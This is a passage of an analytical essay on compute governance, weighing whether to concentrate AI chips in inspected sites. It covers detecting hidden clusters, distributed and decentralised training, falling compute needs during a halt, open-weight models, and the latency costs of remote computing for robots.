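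The case for accepting the loss is less convincing. AI Frontiers argues that inspections would change little because states can already steal most of these secrets. But companies could improve their security, and a rival that had studied their code and methods for years would be much better placed to race ahead if the agreement broke down. The proposal makes more sense for a national regulator, which does not compete with the companies it inspects. Between rivals, it might be acceptable as an emergency measure while engineers finish the more private tools.

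### What access exists today

Inspectors at an AI company can learn what its researchers are planning, read test results and hear from worried staff. At a data centre, they can check what the chips did, including work that the company never mentioned. Because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, inspectors who wanted both kinds of access would often have to deal with two separate firms.

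Outsiders have so far gained access mostly to companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both granted it voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

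The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91) and evaluate their models through an interface or with access to the source code (Article 92). Neither article sets up continuous monitoring of chips.

The US Congress is considering several bills, none of which has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards.

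Governments have less access to data centres. When a foreign buyer needs an American export licence, Commerce Department officials can visit before or after the shipment to check that the goods are going to the destination on the licence. The officials can confirm that chips are in a building, but they cannot tell from such a visit what the chips compute.

In March 2026, the department was drafting rules that would extend licensing to AI chip purchases almost everywhere in the world. According to Capacity's *Washington* (2026), orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a simpler review. Buyers who wanted larger clusters would need clearance before applying, and might have to let US officials visit their data centres. Officials could still change or abandon the draft. If they adopted it, the US would gain access to sites in other countries without giving those countries access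 to its own, which is a poor basis for an agreement between rivals.

### What fewer sites would add

Having fewer sites would reduce the work of physical security, because even small sites need continuous monitoring. A tap is worthless if the operator can lay another cable around it, so Cankaya wants inspectors to monitor the perimeter, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Having fewer sites would not reduce the sampling needed. Inspectors could pool the records of a hundred sites and re-run 300 segments from the whole collection, with the same 95% chance of catching a 1% violation rate as at a single site.

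If each site needs two guards or inspectors on duty at all times, it would have to employ about ten people to cover shifts and holidays. A hundred sites would then need 1,000 people, and a thousand sites 10,000. Three eight-chip H100 servers, just enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit, cost about $750,000 at 2025 prices. Ten salaries could exceed that in about a year, but would be a trivial expense at Colossus 2. Consolidation therefore helps most with small clusters, which are not worth guarding individually, and adds little at the largest sites. This supports the MIRI draft's choice to leave the biggest data centres where they are.

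Fewer sites would also mean fewer places for secrets to leak. The sealed computers handle models and customers' data on machines that the inspectors partly control, and Cankaya sees practically no room for leaks to the inspectors' side. He would prefer such computers in every facility, so that sensitive data never has to leave, but each additional set adds a possible point of failure. One set might fill only three server racks, so governments could afford to protect a few dozen of them extremely well.

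Merging data centres would put more organisations' secrets in one place. If a university, a bank and an intelligence agency moved their chips into one building, the agency would have good reason to keep foreign inspectors out of the whole building. Governments would probably have to keep military and intelligence chips in separate buildings and negotiate different inspection rules for them. That would mean more sites, but inspectors could work in the civilian ones without coming near the most sensitive machines.

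## How much computing could stay outside declared sites

Taps, memory wipes and random samples cover only the chips that inspectors know about, so a consolidation agreement could still miss a good deal of computing power. A government might keep a cluster undeclared, developers might train one model on chips scattered over many places, or training methods might improve until clusters too small for the rules to cover could train a dangerous model. Some of these gaps threaten control of the frontier (the most capable models of the day), while others only limit control over models months or years behind it.

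### Finding undeclared clusters

Outsiders find AI data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, so large ones are much easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, enough to need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

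Smaller sites are harder to identify from their cooling equipment or electricity records. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100e fit in a 12-metre container, with the same type of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings, and many ordinary businesses draw as much power.

The last column of the table shows how long each cluster, running at half its rated speed, would take to perform 10^26 FLOP, about a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

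| Cluster | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Chance of finding it by satellite | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Good | 117 days |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | Poor | 3.2 years |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Close to none | 32 years |

A cluster of 1,000 H100e is too slow to compete at today's frontier, but it could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. How much such a cluster matters therefore depends on how low an agreement sets its limits.

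The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is weak, coming largely from a test of a program by Joshua Clymer that judges from satellite images whether a site is a data centre. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

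However, it is easier to recognise a data centre in an image than to know where to look. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the smaller sites it misses could add up to a significant amount of compute. A large electrical load doesn't prove that a site is an AI data centre either. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, and aluminium smelters and paper mills also draw power around the clock. Somebody would often have to visit a site to find out what it was.

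Inspectors could manage visits to all the larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low but similar to the number of nuclear facilities that international inspectors already monitor. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. Most of these have nothing to do with AI, and a small AI cluster may be in a building that nobody calls a data centre.

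Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could use sales records to trace many of the 4.5 million H100e with no named owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100e in one place could perform 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day. However, the untraced chips probably belong to many small owners who have no plans to work together.

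The estimates are much less certain for deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A site in that range could perform 10^26 FLOP in between 12 days and four months, so it could threaten control of the frontier. Hiding it would probably require a government's help, because it would need many chips, a lot of power and staff who all kept quiet. Since any of the staff could reveal the site, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. Small clusters employ fewer people, so they are also less exposed to whistleblowers.

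Hidden chips would be hardest to find at the start of an agreement. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock would stop growing and would slowly wear out. If policy let the AI industry keep expanding, a million hidden H100e would soon be a negligible share of the world total. Under a halt, a small hidden share would be less reassuring, because the declared sites would not be training models that could keep them ahead of the hidden ones.

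### Training one model in many places

A developer who could use scattered chips might not need a large site at all. The difficulty is that ordinary training requires every group of chips to pool its results after each step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would take over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, sending one update and receiving another would take:

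2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years.

Low-communication training avoids most of them. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
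2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, up to about 500.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
4. The sites exchange these differences, average them, and use the average to update the shared model.
5. All the sites start again from the updated model.

Exchanging results once every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about ten. Also sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 would cut that to a little over a year. Some newer methods reduce the data further by sending only the largest changes and storing the rest to add to the next round.

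However, the copies drift apart while they train alone, so averaging them gives a slightly worse model. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one copy to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training computation. If that trend held, training with 10,000 copies would take about six times as much computation as a single data centre would need for the same result. This penalty is large but not prohibitive, and researchers are reducing it. In *SPICE* (2026), for example, each participant sends fewer numbers to more partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

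The implications for inspectors depend on who owns the chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy debates often confuse distributed training with decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. Decentralised training pools chips from many contributors, ideally with nobody in charge.

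### Several sites under one company

Large companies already train models across more than one data centre, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines an extreme case in which 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect 23 sites in the eastern United States for a 10-gigawatt training run. It assumes ordinary training, in which the sites exchange data after every step. Each step would take about five seconds of computing, and the exchange would have to finish within a quarter of a second to avoid slowing the run by more than 5%.

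A signal would need only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Handling the volume of data would be harder, because the hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and the links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Low-communication methods make such expensive links unnecessary. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distances. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. It also kept working when whole groups of chips failed. Models trained with it averaged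 64.1% on standard tests, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

None of this hides the chips, because even the smallest of Epoch AI's 23 sites would draw about 300 megawatts, thirty times the level at which satellites can detect data centres fairly reliably. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say they think only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations, so a government would have few companies to watch.

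If distributed training lets a developer divide a run among ten declared sites, a separate limit on each site does little to restrict the whole run, so inspectors need to add up the computation used for the model across all sites. Kryś and colleagues expect that a run split among several cloud companies would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information. Inspectors could compare the records themselves at declared sites, so concentrating computing there would make split runs easier to detect.

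### Pooling chips over the internet

Decentralised training is harder to supervise but much smaller. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. The computation used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

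Epoch AI considers this unlikely because the networks would struggle to find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what it took to train the leading models of 2023. This may be optimistic, since Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulations and AI training use chips very differently. A network that attracted $30 billion of equipment, as Bitcoin has, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines, and a training network would have to pay its contributors at least as well.

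The most substantial run since then is the one that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. They trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the usual six operations per parameter for each token, this took:

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

At least 70 participants contributed to the run, with about 17 in a typical round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were working about 94.5% of the time. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on almost twice as much text. Slow connections no longer prevent good results at this scale.

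The scale is still small. Covenant-72B took about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4, so the gap that Epoch AI measured had not narrowed. Growth of 20-fold a year would imply a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, more than twenty times the computation used for Covenant-72B. Another developer, 0G Labs (2026), says it trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. But parameter count alone doesn't show how much computation a run took, and in March 2026 the company was only starting to repeat the training publicly.

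Covenant-72B was also less scattered than its reputation suggests. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s. Under the MIRI draft, each of these eight-chip sets would have exceeded the cluster limit and belonged in a declared site. The participants exchanged their updates through a single company's storage service, Cloudflare's, and a validator chose whose work to include, so an authority that wanted to stop the run would have had a clear place to start.

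Future networks may be harder to stop. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by a supporter of decentralised AI, reports that Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June on thousands of assorted chips, including gaming cards. Pluralis's methods split a model among many machines, so no single machine needs enough memory to hold all of it. A rule requiring AI chips to be kept in declared sites would not cover gaming cards. According to Kryś and colleagues, developers also want networks whose machines coordinate directly, without a central server. Nobody had fully achieved this by mid-2025.

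Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, may be easier to distribute across sites than the rest of training. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and a machine can generate them using a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the start-up Prime Intellect, used more than 800 contributing machines this way. The machines that generated the attempts supplied four times as much computing as those that updated the model. But Kryś and colleagues note that the resulting model seemed to do slightly worse than the one it started from, for unclear reasons.

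This matters because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what models can do. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, describes a recent Anthropic comparison of how well several models predicted text before reinforcement learning and how they finally scored on a general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than both at prediction but scored only 137. If the most productive stage of training is also the easiest to spread out, estimates based only on the amount of computation will understate what decentralised networks can achieve.

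For now, decentralised training mainly weakens control over models well behind the frontier. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need, and that the largest companies can adopt any method that works. Someone could also use these methods to evade an agreement secretly. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends limiting clusters' memory as well as their speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that such limits would nearly double the cost.

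### When less computation is enough

Even if inspectors found every cluster above the limit, better training methods would gradually make the limit too high. At the start of the agreement, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would need two years to reach the draft's ceiling. The table shows how long that cluster would need to train an equally capable model in later years if methods improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, or twice as fast.

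| Start of the training run | Requirements fall threefold a year | Requirements fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| When the agreement begins | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 year later | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 years later | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 years later | 27 days | 3 days |

These figures assume that new methods become public and that they help small runs as much as large ones, though the second assumption may not be true. But even the slower rate would defeat MIRI's hope that a long training run would give someone time to notice it. More efficient chips add to the problem by letting a cluster of a given speed fit in a smaller building with less cooling.

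On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. Grok 4 had taken about five times that many in 2025, and several proposals for regulating AI assumed that frontier models would need more computation every year.

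Most of those Claude models would have fallen below Belfield's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and none would have come near the 10^27 FLOP ceilings in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Both plans also require a licence above 10^25 FLOP, which may have covered many of the models. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP leaves more room for error. But in less than four months, a site of 10,000 H100e, close to the smallest that satellites can find, could perform as much computation as most of these models required.

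The owner of such a site would not necessarily be able to match Anthropic. Before a developer trains a final model, it runs many experiments to find good methods and data, and these need chips too. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had nearly 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about seven hours at half speed, so final training runs can be only a small part of what these companies do with their chips. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An authority that supervised the large data centres could restrain that research even if it sometimes missed a training run.

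Control of frontier AI is most at risk when somebody already has the methods. A company's former employees could take that knowledge with them, or a government could steal it, and a medium-sized hidden cluster might then be enough to undermine control. If computing requirements keep falling, smaller clusters will be enough too.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model lets its user skip the most expensive part of development, and the best ones are not far behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

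The gap between American and Chinese models varies by subject and may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months in cybersecurity and suggests that the overall gap could reach nine months. One reported cause is that the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, which has allegedly led the Chinese developer Zhipu AI to delay its releases. If so, control over computing power still slows developers. But American companies have also made it harder to train new models on the answers their own models give, so chips may not be the whole explanation.

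A downloaded model can run on modest hardware. Covenant-72B takes up 36 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it fits on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The larger Kimi K3 needs about 18 H100s, so an undeclared cluster of 1,000 could hold about 55 copies. Each copy can handle many requests at once, so the cluster would be plenty for a criminal group, but it is very small compared with what the owners of large data centres can run.

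Kryś and colleagues also say that publishing a model gives everyone its abilities, but that using it on a large scale still takes the kind of cluster that inspectors can find. Consolidation could thus limit a campaign that needed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, but not one that needed a few dozen.

The owner of a small cluster could also train an existing model further. The MIRI draft limits such training to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in 73 days at half speed. Training a model in the ordinary way takes several times as much memory as running it, which is an obstacle with the largest models. Smaller open-weight models are easier to improve, and reinforcement learning can add a lot to a model that is already good. Further training probably deserves more attention from inspectors than any other way to get near the frontier with little hardware, but the clusters involved are the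 hardest to find.

An agreement could prevent future model releases, because the developers would be working at declared sites, but it could not undo earlier ones. The capabilities that remained outside its control would therefore depend heavily on the best model published before the agreement took effect.

### A halt would let the trailing models catch up

If governments allow frontier development to continue under inspection, most of these gaps would only let people build models that trail the frontier. Better training methods help large sites as well as small ones, so developers with a thousand times more compute should stay ahead. The public would still have to defend itself against models a few months or years behind the frontier, as it does now. The main exceptions are a large hidden site and the theft of the latest methods.

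During a halt, by contrast, the frontier would stand still, so anything outside the agreement could catch up. Suppose that matching today's best models now takes 10^26 FLOP, and that this requirement falls threefold a year. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e at half speed performs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so it could match them with a one-year training run started about a year after the halt began. A permitted cluster of 16 H100s could do so with a two-year run started a little over four years after the halt began. At the sixfold rate, the waits before training would shrink to about eight months and two and a half years.

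Progress would probably be slower than that. Much of it comes from companies that run experiments on large clusters, and a halt would restrict those experiments even without a ban on publishing research. But existing AI models could still help researchers find better methods, and inspectors would have trouble telling that work from permitted uses. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much progress would slow.

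The halt MIRI has in mind may last decades. If the computing needed for a given result fell threefold each year, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP after ten years. One H100 at half speed can perform that many operations in less than five hours. Ten years of such progress is a bold assumption, but even a much slower decline would eventually leave little that oversight of declared sites could control. Consolidation alone could therefore support only a fairly short halt, and a long one would depend increasingly on restricting research.

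## What distance costs robots and other uses

Moving chips into declared sites would put many of them farther from the people and machines that use them. Distance makes little difference to training, since a developer can send the data to the site and wait weeks for the result anyway. It matters more for inference, where somebody is waiting for each reply, and most for robots, because the scene may change before the reply arrives. The 2024 forum comment that favoured known locations described the effect on robots as a little extra latency. That is roughly right for a robot that folds shirts but wrong for a military drone when an enemy is jamming its radio, and many other uses fall somewhere in between.

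### How much delay distance adds

Latency is the delay before a response, and round-trip time is the part of it spent carrying data to the data centre and back. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds:

2 × 1,000 km ÷ 200 km/ms = 10 ms

Reaching a server in the same building can take just as long. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) ran robots from a computer on the local network, which added 10 to 20 milliseconds of delay. They also cite 13 milliseconds for an earlier robot model with a wired connection in perfect conditions. A signal crosses a building in less than a microsecond, so nearly all of this delay must come from network equipment and software.

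The last column of the table allows 20 milliseconds for the local network and assumes the cable is one and a half times as long as the straight-line distance.

| Distance to the data centre | Minimum round trip in straight fibre | More realistic round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0.5 ms | 21 ms |
| 500 km | 5 ms | 28 ms |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 35 ms |
| 5,000 km | 50 ms | 95 ms |
| 10,000 km | 100 ms | 170 ms |

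On these assumptions, moving a server from 50 to 1,000 kilometres away adds only 14 milliseconds. Moving it to another continent adds much more.

Variation in the delay, known as jitter, can be worse than the delay itself. Engineers can design a robot around a steady delay of 40 milliseconds, but they have much more trouble allowing for one that is usually 20 and occasionally 500. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, call jitter the biggest enemy. A robot's connection can falter when it moves from one WiFi access point to the next, or when its own body blocks the antenna. Robots also have to upload a lot of video, while mobile chip makers have mostly worked on fast downloads. These problems arise in the last few hundred metres of the connection, so they would occur even if the server were in the next room.

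### What people, cars and production lines can tolerate

Chatbot users would hardly notice a distant data centre. Nvidia advertises its robot computer, Jetson Thor, as responsive partly because small language models running on it produce the first word of a reply in under 200 milliseconds and each later word in under 50. The distance to a site 1,000 kilometres away would account for 10 of those 200 milliseconds. Later words arrive in a stream, so distance delays the start of a reply without slowing the rest.

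Software agents call their models many times during a task, so small delays add up. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, 1,000 calls would add 50 seconds. That is tolerable in a task that takes an hour, and running the agent's other software at the same site as the model could avoid most of the delay.

Voice assistants have less time to respond. People in conversation usually answer each other within about a fifth of a second, and sending data to and from a data centre 10,000 kilometres away would take half of that, not counting the model's processing time. A site within 1,000 kilometres would still be fast enough.

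The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal for building European data centres faster, argues that some industrial uses need computing nearby. Its two examples are self-driving cars and cameras that look for defects on a fast production line. It says a delay of a few milliseconds could do serious harm in both cases, but gives no measurements. Neither example makes a strong case for a local data centre.

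If a conveyor belt moves at 2 metres a second and a gate one metre past the camera removes faulty parts, the system has 500 milliseconds to judge each part. During an extra 10 milliseconds of delay, the part would move 2 centimetres, and engineers could correct for this by moving the gate or adjusting its timing. An unpredictable delay would be harder to correct, but a small computer beside the belt could do this kind of inspection without exceeding any proposed limit on clusters.

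A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 centimetres in 10 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds. The extra distance matters in an emergency. A car also has to brake in tunnels and in places with no mobile signal, so emergency braking belongs on board, however close the nearest data centre is. Remote computers can still choose routes or advise a car that has stopped because it cannot interpret a scene.

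### Planning and action in a robot

Traditional factory robots follow movements that engineers have programmed in detail, and need little computing power. The difficult cases are general-purpose robots, which use large AI models to handle unfamiliar objects and instructions. Many have a two-part control system, in which a large "planning layer" interprets the scene and decides what to do, and a small "action layer" turns the decision into movement.

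An action layer that runs 200 times a second has 5 milliseconds for each step. Light in fibre takes that long to reach a data centre 500 kilometres away and return, which leaves no time for calculation. Even Black and colleagues' local network, which added 10 to 20 milliseconds, would be too slow, so the action layer has to stay on the robot.

The planning layer typically updates its plan only a few times a second. At three updates a second, it has about 330 milliseconds for each one. The action layer keeps following the latest plan until the next one arrives, so the robot does not have to stop. Chiam and colleagues conclude that planning is the natural part to move into a data centre.

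The division is less strict in practice, because a remote model can also produce detailed movements if it sends them in batches. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produces a batch of movements, called a "chunk". The VLA that Black and colleagues used produces 50 movements at a time for a robot that carries out 50 a second, so each chunk lasts one second. A simple controller on the robot can carry out one chunk while the remote model computes the next.

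### Seven robots sharing one chip

The most useful figures on remote control come from Chiam and colleagues' test of DreamZero, an Nvidia model with 14 billion parameters. DreamZero generates a video of what should happen next and derives the robot's movements from it. This takes so much computation that Nvidia needed two of its GB200 data-centre chips to run the model about seven times a second. On a Jetson Thor, it would run less than once a second.

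Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero on a B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. Each reply gave a robot its next 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would stall if the next reply took longer than that. The B300 handled requests one at a time, because a single request used its full computing capacity. The researchers assumed a 10-millisecond round trip, with the chip on the same premises as the robots.

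One B300 chip could serve seven robots. 99% of replies arrived within 1.16 seconds, which Chiam and colleagues treat as effectively the worst case, and no robot ran out of instructions. However, they had sped up the model by cutting the number of passes it makes to refine each video, without the usual retraining, and did not check how well the robots would then do their jobs. If the model needs more passes to work properly, each chip will serve fewer robots.

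A longer distance would change these results very little. At a round trip of 50 milliseconds instead of 10, the worst case becomes:

1.16 s − 0.01 s + 0.05 s = 1.20 s

The last column of the table shows how long a robot might take to respond to a surprise that occurs just after its camera takes a picture. In this calculation, the robot sends a picture every 1.6 seconds and switches to each new plan as soon as the plan arrives. It therefore waits up to 1.6 seconds to send the next picture, plus the time for the reply.

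| Round trip | Worst-case reply | Time to spare before a stall | Response to a badly timed surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1.16 s | 0.44 s | 2.76 s |
| 50 ms | 1.20 s | 0.40 s | 2.80 s |
| 100 ms | 1.25 s | 0.35 s | 2.85 s |

The round trip could rise to 450 milliseconds before the worst-case reply took the full 1.6 seconds. Fibre alone would add far less than that anywhere on Earth, but a bad wireless connection could add that much.

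A response time of 2.8 seconds is a more serious problem, and most of it is unrelated to distance. A person walking at a normal pace covers nearly 4 metres in that time. Moving the chip from the factory to a site with a 100-millisecond round trip would add only 13 centimetres. A robot that works near people needs sensors and a simple program on board to stop it before a collision, even if the large model runs in the same building.

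### Smooth movement and quick reactions

Robots can move smoothly and still react slowly, and research on remote control has made more progress on smoothness than on reaction speed. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) counts a robot as running in real time if its next movement is always ready, however old the image that movement is based on. According to *FASTER* (2026), most work on real-time control improves the transitions between chunks of movement and neglects how soon a robot reacts.

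The simplest way to control a robot with a slow model is to have the robot stop after each chunk of actions and wait for the next. If the robot keeps moving while the model works, the new chunk starts from a position that the robot has already left. The new chunk may also follow a different strategy, such as going under an obstacle when the old one was going over it, and switching between them would jerk the arm.

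Black and colleagues developed a method called real-time chunking to prevent this:

1. While the robot is still carrying out one chunk, it sends a new picture to the model.
2. The software estimates how long the reply will take, using the longest of several recent delays.
3. It fixes the movements that the robot will make in the meantime, since the model can no longer change them.
4. The model fills in the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from the fixed part. The old plan's influence fades for movements further in the future.
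5. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it arrives.

Black and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The 480 attempts took 28 hours. The model took 97 milliseconds to produce each chunk, and the local network usually added 10 to 20. The researchers then added another 100 or 200 milliseconds to simulate a larger model or a distant server.

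Real-time chunking completed tasks just as quickly with the extra delay as without it. A robot that stopped and waited got steadily slower as the delay grew. A third method, which averaged overlapping plans, made the arms shake so badly with the extra delay that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

An extra 200 milliseconds is enough time for light to travel 20,000 kilometres through fibre, halfway round the world, and back. Distance alone is therefore a weak objection to consolidation for tasks like these. The method works only if the delay is no more than half the length of a chunk, or half a second for this model.

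The result is much weaker evidence about tasks in which something other than the robot is moving. Pillows and network cables stay where they are while the robot waits for instructions. In simulations of throwing, catching and balancing, the method worked better the more often it updated its plan, and a long delay makes frequent updates impossible. The real tests also did not include walking robots, which have to keep their balance.

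Other methods compensate for part of the delay. *VLASH* (2025) adds up the movements a robot has already committed to, so the model can plan from where the arm will be when the new chunk begins. This corrects for the robot's own movement but not for a person who steps in front of it. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) notes that a reply from the cloud describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. It reviews designs that combine these slow replies with fresh images that a small model processes on the robot. Such a robot could react quickly to simple changes, but it would still have to wait for the large model when only that model can interpret a surprise.

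### On the robot or in a data centre

Robot makers disagree about where to run their models. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, runs its Helix model entirely on board, according to Chiam and colleagues. Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model off the robot, on a single H100. Figure's robots can keep working without a connection, but their model has to run on the computer and battery they carry. Physical Intelligence can use a faster chip and replace it without touching the robot, but the robot depends on the connection.

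Speed and power are more likely reasons than memory for running π0.7 off the robot. Its 5 billion parameters take up 10 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compared a Thor limited to 70 watts with more powerful servers that robots reached over WiFi. Including network delay, the servers responded up to three times as fast as the Thor, and even small models benefited.

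The time a faster chip saves can offset the delay of sending data a long way. Suppose a model takes 150 milliseconds on the robot and a nearby server replies in 50. The server could be up to 10,000 kilometres farther away before it became slower than the robot's own chip, though any jitter on the longer route would reduce this distance.

Power is the other constraint. A humanoid robot stores about 2 kilowatt-hours and draws a few hundred watts in normal use. One of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips draws 1,200 to 1,400 watts, so it would empty the battery in little more than an hour. It also needs liquid cooling. A Thor draws 40 to 130 watts. Even with a small on-board computer, running a model on the robot can shorten its working time by up to about 45%.

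Chiam and colleagues expect most large developers to combine the two approaches, with heavy planning in a data centre and a small model on the robot for movement and safety. They also estimate that sharing a data-centre chip saves scarce materials compared with on-board chips, with savings in advanced silicon when it serves more than about seven robots and in memory when it serves more than about five. A chip running DreamZero can serve barely more than seven. A chip running VLAs should serve more, because it can process requests from many robots together.

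Robot makers already have commercial reasons to move much of their robots' computing off board, so a rule that kept large chips in data centres would often require what they were already doing. The rule would matter more to a factory that wanted data-centre chips on its own premises.

### How a 16-chip limit would treat a factory

Consider a factory with 56 DreamZero robots, which would need eight B300s at seven robots per chip. Nvidia sells eight of them in a single server. It lists the server's 8-bit speed as 72 × 10^15 operations a second, but that figure relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. The ordinary speed is half as high. Divided by the H100's ordinary speed, that gives:

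36 × 10^15 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 18.2 H100e

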